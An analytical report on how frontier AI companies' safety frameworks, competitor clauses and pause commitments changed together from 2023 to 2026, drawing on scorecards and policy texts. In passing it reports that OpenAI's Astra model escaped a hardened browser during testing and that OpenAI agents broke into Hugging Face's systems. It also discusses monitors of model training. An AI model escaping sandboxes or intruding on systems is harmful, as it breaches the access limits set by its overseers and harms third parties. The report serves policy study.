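# Why AI Labs' Safety Commitments Shift Together, and What That Means for Risk

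## What AI companies have promised and how promises can move together

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety commitments. They promise to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and to add protections or hold a model back if the tests find something serious. These commitments began as voluntary, and the companies still choose most of what goes into them. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their rivals have often adopted or revised their commitments at about the same time. In this report, "common movement" means any episode in which several companies change their commitments in the same direction within a short period, whatever the cause.

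If AI developers' judgements about risk shift together, having several developers may offer less protection than their number suggests. Many people find it reassuring to have several, because if each judges the risks for itself, one developer's mistake need not be shared by the others.

### What a framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most advanced ("frontier") models for severe risks and respond to those risks. Most frameworks rest on a promise to strengthen safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that the company specifies. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run.

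*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, compared the frameworks of twelve companies and identified nine recurring elements. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy, and nine set capability thresholds. Pause commitments, which are promises to stop developing or releasing a model if adequate safeguards are not ready, were common but not universal. Nine companies gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

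OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

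For almost sixteen months, no model came close enough to test that promise. Then, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had concluded that the model did cross the threshold, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports. In one expert-led test, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath. The same post lists safeguards, including Astra's refusal of 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, against 59% for an earlier model. Automated monitors could also stop unauthorised actions, and only a small group of testers would at first get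 the model's advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026).

The threshold seems to have had some effect, although it is hard to say how much. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that incident would have prompted new controls under any framework. The episode does show how much a company decides for itself. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it and judged whether the safeguards were good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject while a board committee monitors the process. The leaders can also change the rules. In mid-August, between the first warning and the release, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules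 after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite of the framework was under way.

This discretion makes the frameworks voluntary, and the law has so far only partly limited it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must describe how they define thresholds, but they can choose the thresholds themselves. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth in under three years, is still described as a "voluntary framework".

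### Where the promises came from

AI companies made their first joint promises at the White House on 21 July 2023, when President Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce a set of commitments. They agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks, to protect model weights, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, but they did not name a level of danger at which they would stop. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

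Anthropic added that element two months later. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It was the first frontier safety framework and put into practice an idea METR had introduced earlier that year. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024.

Four days after that, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories, listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), included firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each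 company also agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In September 2024, when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) appeared, three major developers had frameworks and thirteen more companies had signalled that they would have theirs ready by the February summit.

Not all of the original sixteen companies did what they promised. METR's December 2025 list includes ten of them and omits IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It also includes Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the sixteen.

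### Marginal risk and total risk

A company that promises to keep risk low has to decide whether it means total risk, which is the whole chance of harm, or marginal risk, which is the part that one model adds to a stated baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. They also consider it easier to estimate, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data for estimating total risk.

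Whether a marginal-risk threshold shifts with competitors' releases depends on its baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline stays fixed whatever other companies release. A baseline made up of competitors' current models changes whenever one of them releases a new one. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations with frameworks referred, explicitly or by implication, to marginal risk measured against competitors' models. Some of these references amount to a competitor clause, which lets a company change its safeguards according to what its rivals do.

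The rationale for such a clause is that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, attackers can use that one, so strict safeguards on a second model prevent little extra harm. This holds only if attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. The argument is weaker still for accidents. More people will receive bad medical advice if two popular models give it than if one does, and if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

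Small increases in risk can also add up without any company noticing. Suppose, as an invented example, that the yearly chance of some disaster is 10 in 1,000, and five companies relax their safeguards in turn, each adding 1 in 1,000. Each company compares its change with the level of risk the previous company left, so each correctly reports a small marginal risk, even though the total has risen by half, to 15 in 1,000.

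### Four causes of common movement

AI companies may change their safety commitments at the same time without influencing one another, because they are reacting to the same shock or deadline, such as a security breach, an election or a summit. In imitation, one company copies another because the other's choice looks well informed or respectable. In a strategic response, a company changes its commitments because a rival's conduct has altered the drawbacks or benefits of its own safeguards. Finally, companies may agree on what to do, as they did openly at the White House and in Seoul.

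Dates, laggards and stated reasons help to tell these apart.

| Cause | Who moves first | Interval | Who does not follow | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shock or deadline | No consistent leader | Changes bunch around the event | Companies the event did not touch | The event or the deadline |
| Imitation | A prominent company | Long enough to read and adapt its document | Companies that look to other models | Credit to the leader, or borrowed terms |
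| Strategic response | A rival whose move alters others' costs | Short where competition is close | Companies that do not compete with it | The rival's conduct |
| Explicit agreement | Nobody, since the announcement is joint | None | Companies that did not sign | The agreement |

Real episodes are less clear-cut than those in the table. In February 2025, Google DeepMind issued a revised framework on the 4th, Amazon published its first on the 10th, and Meta and Microsoft published their first the same month. A shared deadline, set by an explicit agreement, explains the timing well but not everything in the documents. Williams and colleagues found that all four frameworks make some reference to risk relative to other available models, which the Seoul text had not called for. Anthropic had added a broad competitor clause to its policy the previous October. Imitation or shared commercial pressure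 could explain the resemblance.

The first wave of frameworks raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. Their frameworks did follow Anthropic's, by about three and eight months respectively. But all three companies had just made the White House commitments, and METR's idea was available to anyone, so the other two might have adopted similar frameworks without Anthropic's example. Two footnotes in OpenAI's 2025 framework are better evidence of imitation. OpenAI notes in one that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and in the other that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. These footnotes show that OpenAI borrowed procedures, but not whether it also borrowed a degree of strictness.

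Strategic responses may be the hardest to detect, because a company can respond to a move that its rivals have not yet made. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the older policy had presented some of those industry-wide measures as things Anthropic would do regardless. Anthropic justified the change by saying that a careful developer that paused while others pressed on could leave the world less safe, but added that this situation had not yet arisen. The stated reason concerns rivals, yet there is no earlier move by a rival from which to measure how long Anthropic took to respond.

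The reasons companies give for changing their commitments deserve some caution. The Seoul signatories promised to explain changes in their approach publicly, but they write the explanations themselves. Williams and colleagues observed in October 2025 that none of the frameworks openly mentioned the fear of falling behind commercially, although strict safeguards take time and money. Looking at the companies that did not change their commitments is often more informative. If a competitor faced the same deadline and market but left its commitments unchanged, neither pressure was enough by itself to cause the change.

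### How strict, and how closely linked

Safety commitments have a level, which is how much they require of the companies, and a correlation, which is how closely the companies' choices match. The two are easy to confuse. If five developers are all strict, the level is high, and if all five are lax, it is low, but their choices match equally well in both cases. If three are strict and two are lax, the level is in between and the choices differ.

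*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the strength of twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores vary widely, but a single round cannot show whether companies' commitments change together over time. If Anthropic and Cohere both halved their commitments in the same month, the ratio between their scores would stay the same.

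Correlation affects risk even when average strictness stays the same. Suppose each of the five developers is equally likely to be strict or lax. If each tosses its own coin, all five are lax only once in 32 times. If a single coin decides for all of them, all five are lax half the time. Separate coins are therefore far safer when any one strict company could avert the danger, for example by discovering a flaw and warning the others. The shared coin is safer for a weakest-link risk, where one company's failure is enough to cause harm, because separate coins leave at least one company lax 31 times in 32, while the shared coin does so only half the time.

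Several companies making different safety choices may protect the world better than the same number making the same choice. This is probably true for some dangers, but it needs testing. It rests on the assumption that the companies would choose independently if nothing pushed them together, which their shared history gives some reason to doubt. It also covers two kinds of difference that affect risk differently. Five strict companies that rely on different safeguards may well catch one another's mistakes, but if two of the five have weak safeguards, an attacker has two easy targets.

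## How the written commitments changed from 2023 to 2026

Companies date and publish their frameworks, so anyone can check which of them changed their promises, in which direction, and how close together the changes came. The competitor clause is worth following because it explicitly ties one company's safeguards to another's conduct. It barely existed in 2023, but several companies had some version of it by 2025.

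Williams and colleagues collected the wording up to October 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the later changes in the table themselves.

| Date | Company and document | Provision on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | May loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency", in consultation with governments |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first framework | None |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first framework | None |
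| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | May lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, second framework | Adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| February 2025 | Meta, first framework | A model is critical only if it "uniquely" enables a catastrophe |
| February 2025 | Microsoft, first framework | Counts the help a model gives beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
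| 10 February 2025 | Amazon, first framework | Counts the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second framework | May adjust safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, under several conditions |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, third framework | Drops the general condition, keeps one about security |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Promises less unconditionally, and more if rivals are strict or far behind |
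| April to July 2026 | Anthropic, versions 3.1 to 3.4 | Same promises, with a statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Announces a rewrite of its framework |

### How the competitor clause spread

Anthropic's 2023 exception was very narrow. Its example of an emergency was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help prevent it.

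In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it no longer required another developer to be malicious. The developer only had to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. As GovAI points out, Anthropic put the new clause in a footnote. Anthropic described eleven notable changes in its changelog for that version, but not this one, and wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

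Google DeepMind added a broader and vaguer condition in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025. In the September version, it still argues that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them, but it gives itself clear permission to do less only on security, where it may adjust its recommended security level for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection.

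OpenAI attached the most conditions. Under its April 2025 framework, it must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable safeguards before it can adjust its own requirements. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Finally, it must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim that it is more protective. These conditions make the clause harder to use than Anthropic's, although remaining more protective is easy if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

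Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use the comparison at an earlier stage, when they decide how dangerous a model is. Meta considers a model critical only if a particular catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Microsoft considers how much help the model gives beyond what people can already get, including from models whose weights anyone can download. None of the three wrote that it would lower its safeguards because a rival had done so. But a rival's release could have much the same effect. It raises the baseline, so the next model may never reach the threshold.

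The "at least six" companies out of thirteen therefore have provisions of very different strength. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind allowed themselves to do less if others did less. Amazon's wording is a borderline case. Its only example of an existing tool is internet search, but Williams and colleagues include it because such tools "might include other models". They found no such provision in the frameworks of Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, Shanghai AI Lab or xAI. xAI competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, so competition alone does not seem to have been enough to make a company write one.

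The wording shows little sign of copying either. Anthropic compares its safeguards with "equivalent" ones, OpenAI with "comparable" ones and Google DeepMind with "similar" protocols, and each sets different conditions. The companies may have borrowed the idea from one another or arrived at it separately because they had the same problem.

### Six companies in six months

Five companies introduced their provisions, and Anthropic widened its own, between October 2024 and April 2025. This is a short interval in the 25 months from Anthropic's first policy to the October 2025 brief. How often would the changes fall this close together by chance?

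Suppose that six companies each pick a date at random in a period of length 1, independently of one another, and let *r* be the length of a shorter window. Any of the six dates can be the earliest. If at least *r* of the period remains after the earliest date, each of the other five has probability *r* of falling within the window that follows it. This contributes 6r⁵(1 − r) to the total. The earliest date can also fall in the final stretch of length *r*, in which case all six must be in that stretch, and this has probability r⁶. Adding the two gives

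P = 6r⁵(1 − r) + r⁶ = 6r⁵ − 5r⁶.

Six months out of 25 makes *r* equal to 0.24, and the probability is then about 0.4%, or 1 in 260.

The shared timing is less impressive because the companies were not free to pick any date. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no frameworks before February 2025, so they could not have put a provision into one in 2023 or 2024. They had promised at Seoul to publish by the February summit, and Google DeepMind released its revision shortly before the summit. Four of the six dates fall in one month because of a deadline that everyone knew about nine months in advance.

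Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had an existing framework to change. For three dates, the same reasoning gives a probability of 3r² − 2r³, or about 15%. This slightly understates the chance of such a cluster, because Google DeepMind had no framework to revise until May 2024.

Another problem is that the six-month window comes from the dates themselves. Nobody predicted in 2023 that companies would add competitor clauses within six months of each other, and anyone who searches enough provisions for enough kinds of cluster will eventually find a tight one. The result also depends on which version of Anthropic's exception counts as the first. If it is the September 2023 emergency exception, the six dates span 19 months, and the probability rises from 0.4% to about 56%.

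The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the companies influenced one another. Anthropic's October 2024 revision and OpenAI's April 2025 revision are more interesting than the February cluster, because the Seoul deadline does not explain them. Both companies already had frameworks and revised them to make their safeguards depend more on what rivals did. But two revisions are too few for a statistical test.

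### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, said the biggest change was the move away from an implied commitment to pause.

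Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two capability levels ahead and now specifies them only for the next level. It moved its more demanding security standard, Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. That standard would protect a model's weights from theft by hostile states. Anthropic also removed references to radiological and nuclear weapons and to cyber operations without explanation, although cyber operations had never been a formal category in the policy. As a result, OpenAI now has thresholds for cybersecurity, but Anthropic's current policy has none.

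Another change removed a requirement that seemed close to taking effect. The old policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The case had to explain how Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Some of the work continued. Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

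Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), limits on access, and protections against theft. It promised to keep its defences against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they were. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its procedures.

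Anthropic also added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, estimates the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison with other companies when deciding to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a model above the new research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the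 public version.

The new policy also reversed the way Anthropic's promises depend on its rivals. As GovAI describes it, the company used to start from a high level of safeguards and could reduce them if others were lax. It now starts from a lower level and promises to do more in certain cases, two of which apply only to models above the research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
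- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Before, a lax rival could give Anthropic a reason to lower its safeguards, but its promises didn't change if a rival was careful. Now its promise to match careful competitors lapses if even one developer at the frontier is not careful.

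### Anthropic's reasons and the reaction

Anthropic gave several reasons that have little to do with any particular rival, apart from the fear of leaving the frontier to less careful developers. One was that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

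Anthropic had hoped that clear warnings from such tests would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it found a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over regulation. It also concluded that it might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. RAND had said that its own top security level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

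GovAI also reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is plausible, and it applies to any company with a similar framework, as do the inconclusive tests and the political climate. If other companies weakened their frameworks in 2026, the timing alone would not show that they were following Anthropic, since they had many of the same reasons to make the change.

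Two of the people who wrote the October brief on competitor clauses also wrote GovAI's analysis, which describes an initially "rather negative" reaction that became more favourable. They worried that without a pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and they doubted that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an open change of policy to a promise that Anthropic would break or would escape by arguing that its contribution to the risk was small.

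They also thought that Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals. They argued that if only collective action could solve the problem, Anthropic should be doing more to campaign for regulation. Their most important worry about labs moving together was that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports.

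Some critics had understood the pause commitment as binding and lost trust in Anthropic when it disappeared. GovAI partly agrees with them, because Anthropic had given that impression and had not corrected it. The disagreement is about what the company had promised, and the old policy supports both readings. Its opening summary made a commitment without mentioning competitors, while the footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor did not have equivalent ones. A careful reader could have found the exception, but it seems unreasonable to blame people for believing the summary. It is also hard to say how far Anthropic's commitments fell in February 2026, because the drop looks large to someone who took the summary at face value but smaller to someone who had read the footnote, and part of that smaller drop had already happened in October 2024.

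### Revisions after February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, the company said it remained free to pause in any circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, even where its promises about competitors did not apply. This answered readers who thought version 3.0 ruled out other pauses, but did not restore the old commitment.

The other revisions strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. In late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports, but it also stopped giving the complete version to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must still receive it, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it limited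 access because the company had grown and some of the information was sensitive.

In May, Anthropic also redefined its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and this change is even harder to classify. In February, the threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately funded teams with expert support. The May version applies to a model that can replace a scarce specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. That seems to require more of a model. But the February version covered only weapons with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19, whereas the May version includes weapons that would do comparable damage. Anthropic measures the model's help against what a team could do with the best AI models of 2023, which is a fixed baseline, as in OpenAI's threshold for biological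 weapons.

Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the changes to both thresholds. One way to cross the research threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. In July, Anthropic specified that this criterion would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it enough to keep the overall pace the same.

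As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed the July version as current, but it had kept updating its roadmap. One goal was to find ways around its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Missing it would not have broken any commitment, so at least one non-binding goal has led to finished work. The 19 October roadmap also includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported.

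OpenAI's next revision began for different reasons. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and models were now reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when OpenAI wrote it. OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were part of a general tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach.

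The framework has gaps that a rewrite could fill. The 2025 revision reduced its four risk levels to two. One commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that the two lowest levels might not have done much in practice, but considered them useful for comparing models. Another, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI was still using that framework when it gave Astra the rating on 1 September. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but as of early December the company does not seem to have published the new framework itself, so it is too early to know whether the competitor clause will remain.

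In 2026, the two companies moved in different directions. Anthropic gave up a commitment in February, mainly because of what other developers might do, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August after problems with its own models. This counts against the idea that when one company weakens its commitments, all the others quickly follow. But it is only one comparison, and OpenAI had less to give up because it already had a competitor clause. The catalogue by Williams and colleagues ends in October 2025, so it cannot show whether Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon followed Anthropic's example.

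### Written policy and actual practice

A company can change its practice without changing its framework. OpenAI now requires new monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most capable models. The monitors check the model's internal activity as it processes each small piece of text, and OpenAI aims to be alerted to any worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the computing power required, and that OpenAI had applied it whenever Astra used tools since 7 August, eleven days before it announced the rewrite. The monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. A comparison of the published frameworks would miss both this gap in monitoring and the new requirement.

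A company can also change the text to fit its practice. After its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported several small failures to follow it. Its latest tests finished three days after a three-month deadline, and some left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic extended the interval between tests to six months in the version of the policy it published at the same time. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That may well be true, but the change also made the policy easier to follow.

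On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later, it activated the standard for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level was large numbers of users getting around the model's safeguards, and that the few employees who might be able to steal it added little to the risk. This argument is reasonable, but a company that could not meet the original standard in time might have made the same change and given the same explanation, so readers cannot tell from the text alone which happened.

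Companies now publish separate documents to meet legal requirements, so the voluntary frameworks are a less complete record of their commitments. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three areas its Preparedness Framework tracks. A company that removes a promise from its voluntary framework may still have a similar duty elsewhere.

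Even a large change in a framework can be easy to miss in a comparison of many companies. METR's survey of twelve policies counted those with conditions for halting development or release. Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to hold back any model without adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay when it is far ahead or when all its leading rivals are careful. Both promises include conditions for halting, so a checklist that records only whether a policy has such conditions would show no change.

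## Repeated scorecards as a test of common movement

Several outside groups score AI companies on safety or openness. These scores can show whether the companies change together only if someone scores the same companies at least twice, using questions similar enough that a change in score reflects a change in the company, not just in the test.

### How scorers turn conduct into numbers

The simplest scorecard is a list of yes-or-no questions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split eight promises into 30 such questions. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores safety frameworks on each criterion, from 0% if the framework leaves it out to 100% for exemplary treatment (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from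 AI, gives the evidence to experts, who assign letter grades.

Yes-or-no questions are easier to repeat, but a token effort earns the same point as a thorough one. Answering them also takes more judgement than it seems to. Two researchers in the White House study separately answered all 480 questions (30 for each of 16 companies) and agreed on only 363 before discussing the rest.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

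The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven reviewers graded evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, and some graded only the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas, using a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

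Eight of the nine companies also appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), so their grades can be compared.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Framework, winter 2025 | Framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
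| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

Four companies' overall letter grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same, so by that measure the companies did not move together. The underlying scores look more uniform, because seven of the eight fell and only Meta's rose. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, at least seven of the eight would move in the same direction about 7% of the time.

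Most of that uniformity comes from tiny changes, though. Among the three leaders, Anthropic lost 0.01, roughly the effect of one reviewer lowering one grade by one step. OpenAI fell 0.03 and lost a letter, while Google DeepMind fell 0.07 and kept its letter. Two weaker companies, xAI and DeepSeek, each lost more than half a point, and Meta improved. One would not expect such different changes if the same pressure had affected all of them equally.

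Risk assessment comes closest to common movement. Six companies' grades fell, Google DeepMind's stayed the same and Meta's rose. The indicators for this area had not changed, but the reviewers were grading how well each company had tested its current flagship model, and they may expect more testing as models become more capable. The panel also had a new member. Higher expectations or the change in the panel could lower most of the grades without any company doing less than before.

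The index's two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, probably don't explain the overall decline. Both belong to the current harms area, where scores rose for four of the eight companies and fell for only two.

### Four companies and one promise

The reviewers found something much closer to common movement on pause commitments. Only five of the nine companies had published a framework, and the reviewers said that four of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or voided their promises to pause. They thought the thresholds of the fifth, xAI, were "effectively non-binding".

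This partly fills the gap left by the catalogue of competitor clauses, which ended in October 2025. It does not show that the others followed Anthropic, because the change the Future of Life Institute describes at OpenAI is the competitor clause of April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its main promise. The specific criticisms of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta come from a single reviewer. Google DeepMind's case is less clear-cut than the finding suggests, since the company had removed its broadest competitor condition in September 2025. The four companies seem to have moved in the same direction, but over a long period.

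There is also a selection effect. A company can only weaken a promise it has made, so the companies that had promised the most also had the most commitments they could weaken.

Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- even though, over the same months, the company gave up its promise to hold back unsafe models. One reviewer thought this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but reviewers also considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited it for outside reviews and for having an officer responsible for the policy. Among the other three companies that had weakened their promises, the framework grade rose for Meta, stayed the same for OpenAI and fell for Google DeepMind.

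The institute notes that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. If so, companies may have been moving together in two ways at once, towards more detailed documents and towards weaker promises to pause. These changes would partly offset each other in a single grade for the whole framework, making the grade a poor guide to either.

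### Who kept the White House promises

The White House commitments allow a different comparison, because the companies all agreed to nearly the same text. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that the 16 signatories had kept their promises. The companies' conduct still differed widely, with OpenAI scoring highest at 83.3%, Apple lowest at 13.3%, and an average of 53.3%.

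The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers suspect the promises suited the first group's business better. The scores track membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, even more closely. The forum's six members took the top six places, and all six had signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7%. Early signing and membership overlap so much that the study cannot separate their effects.

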